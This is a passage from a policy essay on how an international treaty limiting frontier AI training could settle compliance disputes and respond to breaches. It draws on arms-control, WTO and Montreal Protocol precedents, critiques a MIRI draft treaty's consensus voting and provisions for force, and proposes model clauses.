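Experts can also lack the authority to say who was responsible. The International Peace Institute (2017) explained that this depended on the type of investigation. Inspectors acting under Article IX examine whether a state has used a chemical weapon, but the fact-finding mission in Syria had no mandate to attribute responsibility. A separate UN investigation had that mandate until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. The parties to the convention then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let their own inspectorate name those responsible in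 Syria. Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017. An AI treaty should give its experts the power from the start to say whether a forbidden training run took place and who carried it out.

### Two meetings without a finding

The Biological Weapons Convention has only a support unit with three full-time staff, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Its parties agreed in 1991 that any of them could call a consultative meeting of all parties, to take place within 60 days. The accused state cannot prevent the meeting, but it can block a finding of breach because the parties reach conclusions by consensus.

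Cuba was the first to call such a meeting. It claimed that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make his plane visible to another aircraft. After the meeting in August 1997, its British chair and six colleagues reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

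Russia called the second meeting in 2022 and accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it and presented their evidence in September. Many governments rejected the Russian claims, but the final report could only record that the parties had not reached consensus. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, but only Russia and China voted in favour, with three members against and ten abstaining.

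Even if the United States was innocent in both cases, it could not obtain a finding that cleared it, and a guilty state would also have left without a finding. The meetings put each side's arguments on record, which helps outsiders form a view, but a government that wants others to join in sanctions needs more than those arguments. An AI agreement that gave its parties only a right to meet would probably have the same weakness.

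### Private commissions of two

American and Soviet negotiators preferred to discuss suspected breaches in private. Under START I, a commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. The commission decided by consensus and kept its proceedings confidential. Its successor under New START worked the same way. Wasil and colleagues note that the two governments resolved their disputes over START I through this commission and other diplomatic channels.

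Privacy helps because it lets a government change its conduct without admitting that it was wrong. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States had placed over missile silos during construction, which hid the silos from satellites. The United States made the shelters smaller, and the issue faded.

Such a commission works only if both sides attend. Russia stopped meeting in the New START commission after October 2021 and called off a session planned for Cairo in November 2022. The United States declared Russia in breach two months later, but no third party could rule on the alleged breach or convene the commission without Russia.

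The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty went worse, although the two sides did meet. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised a suspected Russian cruise missile with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. Russia complained that the charge was too vague to answer. The United States said it had given enough detail to identify the missile, but did not name the missile publicly until late 2017. The treaty's commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017, but did not settle the dispute.

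According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and then over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, to make it look legal. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch tube and said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, saying that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at it. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the treaty had no neutral experts who could have examined test data. The United States withdrew later in 2019.

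A frontier AI dispute could easily take this course. A guided tour of the chips would not settle it, so a commission should have a right to the operator's records from the start.

The United States and China do not yet have a commission. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either country would assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The public texts on the incident channel do not oblige either government to answer questions. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reported that the two defence departments held the first meeting of a crisis communication working group on 2 and 3 November, and that the two countries had made little use of an earlier hotline after restoring it in 2023. Adding a sentence that requires each side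 to answer within a fixed time would improve the AI channel without a new institution.

### Trade disputes since the Appellate Body stopped

The World Trade Organization went much further than any arms treaty in taking the decision away from the accused. A member that believes another is breaking the rules first requests consultations. The respondent has 10 days to reply and 30 to begin talks. If it misses either deadline, the complainant can immediately request a panel, usually three experts who decide the case. Otherwise, the complainant can request a panel 60 days after requesting consultations. These periods are shorter for urgent matters, including disputes over perishable goods.

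The respondent can block the panel once, but at the next meeting the members must set it up unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to. They adopt the panel's report under the same rule. Before 1995, they needed a consensus in favour, so the losing side could block a report. The European Community did so in 1993 and 1994, when panels ruled against its banana import rules.

Brazil is at an early stage of this procedure. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that members considered the request on 24 November. The United States could delay the panel by objecting, but could not prevent it. It could still appeal an adverse ruling, which would keep the ruling from taking effect.

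WTO appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. WTO members can appoint judges only by consensus, and the United States, which accuses past judges of exceeding their powers, has refused to agree to new ones. The EU told other members that the WTO has not guaranteed binding, two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body meeting, 24 October 2025* (2025). A government that loses before a panel can now appeal "into the void", which leaves the ruling pending. The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

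On 25 September, the United States blocked the selection of new WTO Appellate Body judges for the hundredth time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). In February, it had appealed a ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act to the same body, which it keeps empty (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

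The system still partly works, since many governments choose not to appeal. Others have joined an interim appeal arrangement, which the EU calls a stop-gap, but it binds only those who accept it. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* reports that the United States and India have not joined.

The WTO's drafters prevented members from vetoing any decision in a case, but still let them veto the appointment of judges. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by keeping judges in office until they are replaced, or by having an outside official fill any seat that stays empty for more than a month.

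### What each voting rule does

The effect of a voting rule is clearest from the perspective of the suspected state. For example, a council of 41 states, the same size as the chemical weapons council, might have to decide whether to inspect one of its members.

| Rule | Votes required | What the suspect needs to prevent an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus to act | All 41 agree to inspect | One objection, its own |
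| Two thirds to act | 28 in favour | 14 members who oppose, abstain or stay away |
| Majority to act | 21 in favour | 21 members who oppose, abstain or stay away |
| Three quarters to stop | 31 against inspecting | 31 votes |
| Consensus to stop | All 41 against inspecting | Every vote, including the accuser's |

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the three-quarters rule to challenge inspections and excludes the accuser and the suspect from the vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can ensure that the inspection goes ahead by declining to block it. To discourage frivolous requests, the Council later reviews whether the accuser abused its right and can consider making it pay part of the cost. Neither safeguard has been tested in practice because the procedure has never been used.

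Most other substantive decisions in that Council need the support of two thirds of all members. In April 2018 Russia proposed a joint investigation of the Salisbury poisoning. Six members voted in favour, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. The abstentions had the same effect as votes against, because Russia needed 28 votes in favour.

A *veto* gives a few named states the power to block a decision, which every state has under consensus. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia's veto in the Security Council has protected Syria. By contrast, the IAEA's 35-member board can find a breach by majority. In June 2025, 19 members voted to find Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, despite opposition from Russia and China. Israel attacked Iran the next day. It had prepared the attack long before, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it, but drafters should expect governments to use a formal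 finding to justify actions they have already planned.

### A council of two

The dispute article in the MIRI draft follows the Chemical Weapons Convention but sets shorter deadlines. A party must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues say even five days may be too long. An accuser that is not satisfied with the explanation can ask the Executive Council to judge the matter or to order a challenge inspection. The Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.

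Scher and colleagues name the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model for challenge inspections but reverse its voting rule. Under their proposal, an inspection happens only if its Council approves it by consensus. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and neither has to recuse itself when it is the suspect.

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports a training run of 5×10²⁴ operations, five times the draft's limit, in an undeclared building in Texas. China notifies the United States and the Council. On the fifth day the United States answers that the building holds backup files. China requests an inspection, the United States votes no, and the request fails. The United States can also prevent the Council from finding a breach and can veto any decision by the technical body. China could block the same steps if the building were in Inner Mongolia. The Council can therefore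 serve as a neutral arbitrator, as MIRI's summary suggests it may, only when the suspect is a third country that neither power wants to shield.

Scher and colleagues justify this structure on practical grounds. They argue that no AI agreement can work without the two leading powers, and that a small council can act quickly. They also expect each power to insist on checking the other with its own intelligence services, so they require both powers to run independent verification efforts and want both to give up as little autonomy as possible. These are good reasons for a small council, but they do not explain why a suspect should vote on its own inspection, except that neither power might sign otherwise.

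The dispute article does have some safeguards. The accuser sends its concern to the Director-General and the Council as well as the suspect, so the suspect cannot deny having been asked. The short deadlines are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act alone. A party can also complain that another has misused the draft's "Protective Actions". A state may take these actions, which range up to military strikes, on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The Council reviews such an action afterwards, but again by consensus, so the state that carried it out can block a finding against itself.

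In the Texas example, China would therefore have an unsatisfactory answer, no inspection, no finding and a treaty right to act on its own evidence. That is dangerous between two nuclear powers. Under the draft, a disagreement between them stops the inspection of a suspected secret training run. The draft handles declared runs much better, because inspectors from both powers must approve the larger ones, so a disagreement keeps the run from starting.

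Excluding the suspect from the vote would leave the accuser as the only voter. This is tolerable for inspections. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory also limits harassment, and under New START neither side needed a vote to inspect the other's bases. The two powers could each have a fixed number of inspections to use as they liked. For a finding of breach, however, the accuser would be ruling on its own accusation, so somebody else has to decide.

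### Neutral experts and secret evidence

Each government will judge its rival's conduct for itself whatever the treaty provides, and it can do so quickly, using intelligence it would never show anyone else. But it cannot persuade other countries on its own. A neutral panel is more convincing to them, and the suspect may find it easier to back down to engineers than to its rival. Neutral experts would be hard to recruit, though, because few people understand frontier training and many of them have worked for American or Chinese companies. They would also depend on the information governments gave them.

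Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to share what they know with the technical body, and they promise to protect secrets and informants. But under their draft, the body passes everything it receives to the United States and China and does not "filter or withhold" anything. Read literally, if China reported a secret American laboratory, the body would have to forward the report to Washington, where officials could look for the source and empty the building. China would probably not share such a report. Drafters should exempt information about a council member from release to that member, at least until inspectors have arrived.

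How strong the evidence must be should depend on what follows from it. To use invented numbers, suppose that one suspicious site in 20 really breaks the rules, and that an intelligence source correctly reports 90 per cent of breaches but also wrongly reports 10 per cent of innocent sites. After one report of a breach, the probability that the site is guilty is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent.

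A probability of 32 per cent is ample reason to inspect but far too low to justify sanctions. A second report from an equally reliable, independent source raises it to 81 per cent, and a third to about 97 per cent. If all three reports come from the same informant, it stays at 32 per cent. The United States made the mistake of relying too heavily on one source before invading Iraq in 2003, when it told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. The claim rested largely on the word of a defector who later admitted that he had lied.

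The draft's phrase "credible evidence" does not set the point between 32 and 97 per cent at which a government may act, but international practice offers some guidance. The chemical weapons investigators in Syria looked for "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible. Wasil and colleagues report that in 2024 the investigators' organisation described allegations of chemical weapons use in Ukraine as "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official inspection. The International Court of Justice requires stronger proof for grave charges, but in the 1949 Corfu Channel case it let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the direct evidence was. A state that controls a suspected data centre also controls access to the direct evidence.

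Inspectors can also use secret intelligence without relying on it as proof. In February 1993 the IAEA's staff showed its board American satellite pictures of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and asked to visit them. North Korea refused. That April the board found North Korea in breach without having to establish what was at the sites. A similar rule for AI would let an accuser keep its informant secret, because inspectors would use the intelligence only to decide where to go.

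The following clause is for an agreement between two powers. It combines free inspections with a panel and the WTO's rule that the accused cannot block a finding alone:

> (1) A Party may ask the other to explain any activity that raises doubt about its compliance. The other Party shall preserve all relevant records from that moment, acknowledge the request within 12 hours and answer within 72 hours with data that inspectors can check. (2) If the doubt remains, the requesting Party may send inspectors to the location on 48 hours' notice, up to [ten] times a year, without further approval. (3) Either Party may refer the case to five experts, none of them a national of either Party, chosen by lot from a list that both approve when this Agreement enters into force. Experts stay on the list until successors replace them. (4) Within 14 days the experts shall report what happened, who was responsible,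 and whether the evidence clearly shows a breach. They shall treat a refusal to provide answers, records or access as a separate breach, and may draw conclusions from it. (5) Their finding stands unless both Parties agree to set it aside.

In the Texas case, China could have a finding within 19 days if inspectors arrived on the fifth day and China referred the case at once. The forbidden model might well exist by then, so the procedure cannot replace continuous monitoring. Either power may also refuse to let five foreigners judge its most secret laboratories. A weaker version could have the experts report only the facts and let each government decide whether they amount to a breach. This would still have provided the independent test data missing from the missile dispute.

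## Sanctions and other responses to a breach

A finding that a state has trained a forbidden model changes little unless other governments act on it. Their options range from publishing the finding to destroying the data centre, and diplomats usually rank them by severity. The more severe responses are harder to justify in law and harder to undo.

| Response | Legal basis | Main condition | Case |
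|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity and help | The treaty's compliance procedure | A doubt about compliance | Russia and the ozone treaty, 1995 |
| Loss of votes or benefits | A clause in the treaty | A decision by the members | Syria, 2021 |
| Trade and export restrictions | A treaty clause or the law of countermeasures | Proportion to the injury | Bananas, 1999 |
| Financial sanctions | A Security Council decision or national law | For new UN sanctions, nine votes and no veto | Iran, 2025 |
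| Suspension of the treaty | Vienna Convention, Article 60 | A material breach | Intermediate-range missiles, 2019 |
| Force | UN Charter | An armed attack or Security Council authorisation | Iraq, 1981; Iran, 2025 |

A government needs no permission for an unfriendly act that breaks no duty, such as ending aid or refusing to sell chips it never promised to sell. If the response would otherwise be unlawful, the government must justify it as a countermeasure. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, it must first call on the other state to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate, though in an emergency it may act before the last two steps. The measure must not involve force, and it must aim at compliance rather than punishment, be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the breach ends.

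The United States relied on these rules in 2023 when it stopped sending Russia data under New START. It called the step proportionate and reversible, and offered to resume if Russia did. The countermeasure was arguably lawful, but it did not get Russia to resume.

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leave open whether a state that has not been injured may take countermeasures. This matters for AI because a secretly trained model may not have harmed anyone yet. But the articles treat every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all of them, as a breach of a disarmament treaty can. Drafters should therefore state in the treaty that breaching its limits on training has this effect.

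### When cheating pays

Cheating does not pay if

*d* × *r* × *P* > *G*,

where *d* is the chance that others detect the breach, *r* the chance that they then respond, *P* the loss their response causes and *G* the gain from cheating. With *d* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.5, the cheat faces a 30 per cent chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 3.3 times the gain. If racing ahead alone is worth 5 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 4, the gain is 1, and the state must expect to lose more than 3.3 when others catch and punish it.

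| Chance of detection | Chance of a response | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.3 times the gain |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 times the gain |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 times the gain |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 16.7 times the gain |
| 0.6 | 0 | No penalty is enough |

The last row describes a state that can veto every response. Better inspection does not help in this case, because others would detect more of the state's breaches and still do nothing. The United States and China would both have such a veto under the MIRI draft, so each would have to fear only unilateral action by the other.

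The penalty can be smaller if the response also takes away the gain. If the other parties stop the training run or make the state delete the model, the violating state keeps its gain only in the 70 per cent of cases where it escapes a response. The penalty then has to exceed the gain by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. This assumes that nobody has kept a copy of the model, which is hard to verify.

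The calculation works badly if a government expects the first superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, because there may be no fine or embargo that would hurt it 3.3 times as much as it expects to gain. Other states would then have to stop the project before it succeeds, or persuade the government that superintelligence would not give it permanent dominance.

### Help, with trade limits behind it

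The Montreal Protocol's compliance procedure is based on the assumption that a party that fails to comply may need money or advice. A committee of ten parties hears cases brought by the secretariat, other governments and states that expect to miss their own targets. It can recommend assistance, a formal caution or the suspension of rights under the protocol, including access to funds.

In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the 1996 deadline. The parties to the Montreal Protocol supported foreign funding for the phase-out and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals to a few former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the restriction but ended CFC production in 2000, almost five years late, after donors had helped pay to close the factories. A delay that long would do more damage to a limit on frontier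 training than it did to the effort to protect the ozone layer.

Publicity has also worked under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions soon fell without any formal sanction. The factories were making cheap foam insulation, and the government had no strategic reason to protect them.

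The protocol is much tougher on non-parties. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to those countries too. They later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. This exemption made the bans easier to defend as environmental policy, since a country could keep its trade without joining.

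The bans made staying outside unattractive, because a non-party lost foreign customers and supplies. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, apparently in part for this reason. Every UN member had joined by 2009, though the fund for developing countries and the arrival of substitutes also contributed.

An AI agreement could combine money and trade limits as the Montreal Protocol did, but more is at stake. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because a share price reflects many years of expected profit. Scher is still right that governments and companies would give up far more, so a trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would have to cause them far greater losses to change their minds.

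### Taking away a vote

Syria was the first member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to lose its voting rights, according to Newsday. It lost them for using sarin and chlorine in the March 2017 attacks that the OPCW's investigators had blamed on its air force. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored these weapons and what it still held, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

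The members then used Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets them restrict a party's rights if it ignores such a request. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) records the decision of 21 April 2021, which barred Syria from voting, standing for election to the Council or holding any office, but left all its obligations in place. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against but had no veto.

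The suspension came four years after the attacks and took away little that President Bashar al-Assad needed. To Vima called it largely symbolic, though meant as a political message. Syria did not meet the conditions while Assad ruled. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government began to cooperate.

The wording of the 2021 decision made it hard to restore Syria's vote. The Director-General first had to report that Syria had completed every required measure, but the new government, though willing to comply, still had to find weapons that the old one had hidden. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) therefore let the Executive Council decide in light of "any progress made", and stated that this set no precedent. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reported that the Council restored the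 rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, after Syria had amended its declaration and taken first steps towards destroying what remained.

A suspended state has little reason to take the first steps if it must meet every condition before regaining any rights. An AI treaty should let members restore rights in stages, for example access to shared computing once inspectors are back in the data centres, and the vote once the inspectors have accounted for every chip. The treaty should also keep the suspended state bound by its duties, as the OPCW did, because expulsion would end the inspectors' right of entry.

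### Trade retaliation and its cap

A WTO member that wins a case may retaliate if the loser keeps breaking the rules, but it may suspend trade concessions only up to the level of the harm it suffers. In April 1999, more than three years after the United States had brought its final complaint about European banana rules, arbitrators let it retaliate by $191.4 million a year, not the $520 million it had requested. The United States put 100 per cent duties on goods such as handbags and bed linen, and lifted them in 2001 after the European Union agreed to change its rules.

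A cap that limits the penalty to the harm caused looks far too low under the deterrence condition. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a breach is both detected and penalised, such a penalty deters a cheat only when its gain is less than 30 per cent of the harm. The cap works in many trade disputes because tariffs are public, so detection is nearly certain, and retaliation continues every year until the loser complies. The loser can end the breach by changing a law, and both governments expect to need each other's markets for decades. The low cap also keeps a single dispute from becoming a trade war.

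But such retaliation depends on the size of the country retaliating. When Antigua won a case over American restrictions on internet gambling, arbitrators in 2007 allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year instead of the $3.4 billion it claimed. The United States had still not complied a decade later.

A state might breach an AI limit only once, in secret, and gain a lasting lead. Retaliation that began three years later might end the breach, but the state would keep what it had gained in the meantime, including its engineers' knowledge of how they built the model. The harm would also be hard to price, because other countries would have lost security rather than export sales. WTO-style retaliation could suit smaller, recurring failures, such as late reports or unpaid inspection fees, but a forbidden training run requires a response within days, at a level fixed in advance.

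### Iran and the sanctions a veto could not stop

New UN sanctions need nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made it easier to restore earlier sanctions after a breach, through a procedure that became known as *snapback*. The Council's Resolution 2231 lifted those sanctions, but any participant in the deal could report significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that vote.

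The dispute escalated on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA board found that Iran had failed to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow, according to DW. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites nine days after that.

On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. They had offered to delay it if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns over its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that in the September vote, four members supported continued relief, nine opposed it and two abstained. Russia and China voted for continued relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning on 27 September. The sanctions freeze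 Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

In terms of the deterrence condition, snapback raised the chance of a response. It also shows that drafters must specify carefully who can trigger a response. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the other 14 Council members opposed this, most of them because the country was no longer a participant.

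Russia and China then resisted monitoring of the sanctions, which they maintain ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work, and that the two countries had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which was due to end nine days later, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but the UN now has no panel to report violations. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*, an Associated Press report, suggested that Western states might set up their own monitoring team, as they did after a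 Russian veto ended the panel for North Korea in 2024.

The negotiators had protected the decision to restore sanctions, but the mandate of the staff needed to monitor them still required a new vote every year. A treaty can avoid this problem by assigning its inspectors to monitor the sanctions, and funding that work, for as long as the sanctions last.

Restored sanctions have not brought inspectors back to the uranium either. NDTV reported that Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent before the June 2025 strikes, a short technical step from weapons grade, and that the IAEA has been unable to verify the stockpile since. Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites after the IAEA board passed another resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In September 2026 the board asked its director general to report the matter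 to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Iran still denies that any UN measure binds it, as in its letter of 2 December, quoted in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

No one can separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the bombing, which came first. The United States had also abandoned the deal in 2018, when inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. China's delegate told the Security Council that this withdrawal had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and left it "no choice" but to scale back compliance. Iran's own choices mattered too, but a penalty does little to deter a state that expects to suffer it whether or not it complies.

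### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows parties to stop performing a treaty in response to another party's breach only if the breach is *material*, meaning either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A forbidden training run would almost certainly qualify, but submitting a form two days late would not.

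The consequences depend on the number of parties. In a treaty between two states, the victim may suspend or end the whole treaty. In a larger one, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a specially affected state can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Lawyers usually connect this last rule with disarmament. A state relying on Article 60 must normally give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

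In February 2019, the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty over a Russian missile suspected of violating it. Russia suspended the treaty in return and kept the missile in service. The suspensions restored equality between the two sides by freeing both to build the missiles the treaty had banned.

If one country breaks an AI limit and all the others respond by lifting it for themselves, the breach has started the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives way to any special rule in the treaty, so drafters can let countries suspend benefits, such as technology sharing, but require them to keep the limits and inspections in place. A government that believes its rival is about to win may ignore such a rule, but governments would be more likely to keep following it if other penalties worked quickly.

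### Withholding chips and computing

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes using AI's unusually narrow supply chain to reward members and penalise outsiders. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical support and costs. Outsiders would receive no advanced chips or chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Members' citizens and companies could not fund, equip or teach forbidden research anywhere.

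The same measures could punish a member that broke the rules. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council could also order closer monitoring, make a violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Extra monitoring is a sensible first step if the breach may have been an accident, because it raises the chance of detecting another breach without cutting off an innocent industry.

Denying a country new chips works slowly. The MIRI team expects a non-party's stock to shrink as chips break down or become obsolete. Meanwhile, a large data centre could use its existing chips to complete another forbidden run within hours of an embargo. Denial is therefore much more effective against a country that has few chips and wants many than against one of the two leading powers. It would be especially hard to use against the United States, because US companies design most of the chips and US allies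 in Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to join the embargo.

Another difficulty is that the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so a treaty sanction that cut off those chips would add little to the existing controls. These controls have also given China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and the more it succeeds, the less it will need foreign chips. MIRI's team considers China's progress slow.

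The controls could in principle make the reward more attractive, since China would gain more from regaining access than from keeping access it had never lost. But China would have to believe the offer. Suppose it values access at 10 and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States would cut it off again for unrelated reasons, even if China complied. The promise of continued supply is then worth only 6 to China, so a breach puts only 6 at risk. The new American limits on remote access just before the Shenzhen summit cannot have raised China's confidence in such a promise.

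Members could partly remedy this by basing some of the reward in countries that neither power controls. They could place shared, jointly guarded clusters there and guarantee each compliant state a share of the computing for several years at a time. Washington could still interfere, because the clusters would probably contain American-designed chips, but doing so would break a promise to many governments at once.

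The following clause makes the first penalties automatic. It assumes that a panel of neutral experts has already decided whether there was a breach.

> (1) Seven days after the experts report a clear breach, all other Parties shall stop supplying AI chips and chip-making equipment to the Party in breach, and that Party shall lose its vote and its access to shared computing. These measures require no further decision. (2) The other Parties may delay or end the measures by a two-thirds vote, and may lift them in stages as the Party returns to compliance. The Party in breach shall not vote. (3) The Inspectorate shall monitor the measures while they last and report publicly on them, using staff and funds that do not depend on a further vote. (4) The Party in breach remains bound by all limits and shall continue to admit inspectors. (5) If the breach was accidental and the Party has stopped it,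 deleted the model and admitted inspectors within the seven days, the measures shall not begin.

Paragraph 5 gives a government a reason to act against its own company at once. In an agreement with only two parties, the two-thirds vote in paragraph 2 would leave the decision to the injured party. The clause cannot stop either power from ignoring it, but it removes the need to assemble a majority to punish a powerful country.

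### Protective actions and the use of force

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than any treaty in force. Its Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes. A party may take them before a suspected project has begun, if the start is imminent, and may target another party, a private group or a state that never joined.

The draft requires these actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, they must follow milder steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. A state may not use them to change another state's government or take its territory, and it must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

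Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that deterrence is essential to the agreement. Most treaties leave the possibility of force unstated, but the drafters argue that governments will act anyway if they feel threatened enough, and that a clear warning strengthens deterrence. Mentioning force in the treaty also allows the treaty to restrict its use. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as evidence that states already use such methods.

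The Syrian case offers some further support. In September 2013, after the United States had threatened air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept enough to use sarin again in 2017.

The legal case against the article is strong. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states. The main exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that is clearly about to happen, but many reject any earlier use of force. A training run is not an armed attack, and it may be years away from harming anyone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn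 it.

Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by having the parties recognise in advance that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. Lawyers also generally consider the ban on aggression a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that a treaty conflicting with it is void. Parties could perhaps consent to some actions on their own territory, though it is disputed how far a state can do so years ahead. A non-party has neither consented to such actions nor promised not to retaliate. It also has no duty under the treaty to stop training, so sabotaging its computers would not count as a countermeasure.

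The threshold for action adds to the danger. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above 10²⁴ FLOP is an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025, took about five times that much compute to train. A government could claim that a secret run no larger than the one for gpt-oss-120B justified a military strike. The requirements of necessity and proportionality should rule this out, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether they are met.

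Whether force makes the world safer depends partly on how the risk it removes compares with the risk it creates. Suppose a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and an attack would stop it half the time. The attack then removes 5 percentage points of risk. If it also has more than a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, and the two disasters are equally bad, it does more harm than good. Someone who puts the danger of the project at 1 per cent could accept an escalation risk of only half a per cent, which would rule out almost any strike between nuclear powers. The MIRI team considers superintelligence more catastrophic even than nuclear war and would accept a higher risk of escalation.

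The estimate that an attack would succeed half the time may be too high. In Iran, bombing damaged the enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to say where the uranium was. Model weights are much easier to move, since a copy fits on a few disks. A state that expected a strike could spread its chips over more sites, bury them, or hurry to finish its project. It would also have good reason to stop declaring its chips to inspectors. The MIRI team itself warns that countries may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not certain they can stop an unsanctioned project.

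Military action can also continue long after the first target is hit. NDTV reported in September 2026 that a war in Iran more than six months old had reached a stalemate. According to Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*, Iran's deputy UN ambassador dates that war to American attacks on 28 February and says that it and the June 2025 strikes killed more than 5,000 people. These are one side's claims, but they show how a government under attack will describe events, whatever a treaty requires it to regard as provocative. Iran, too, invokes Article 51 to justify its military response.

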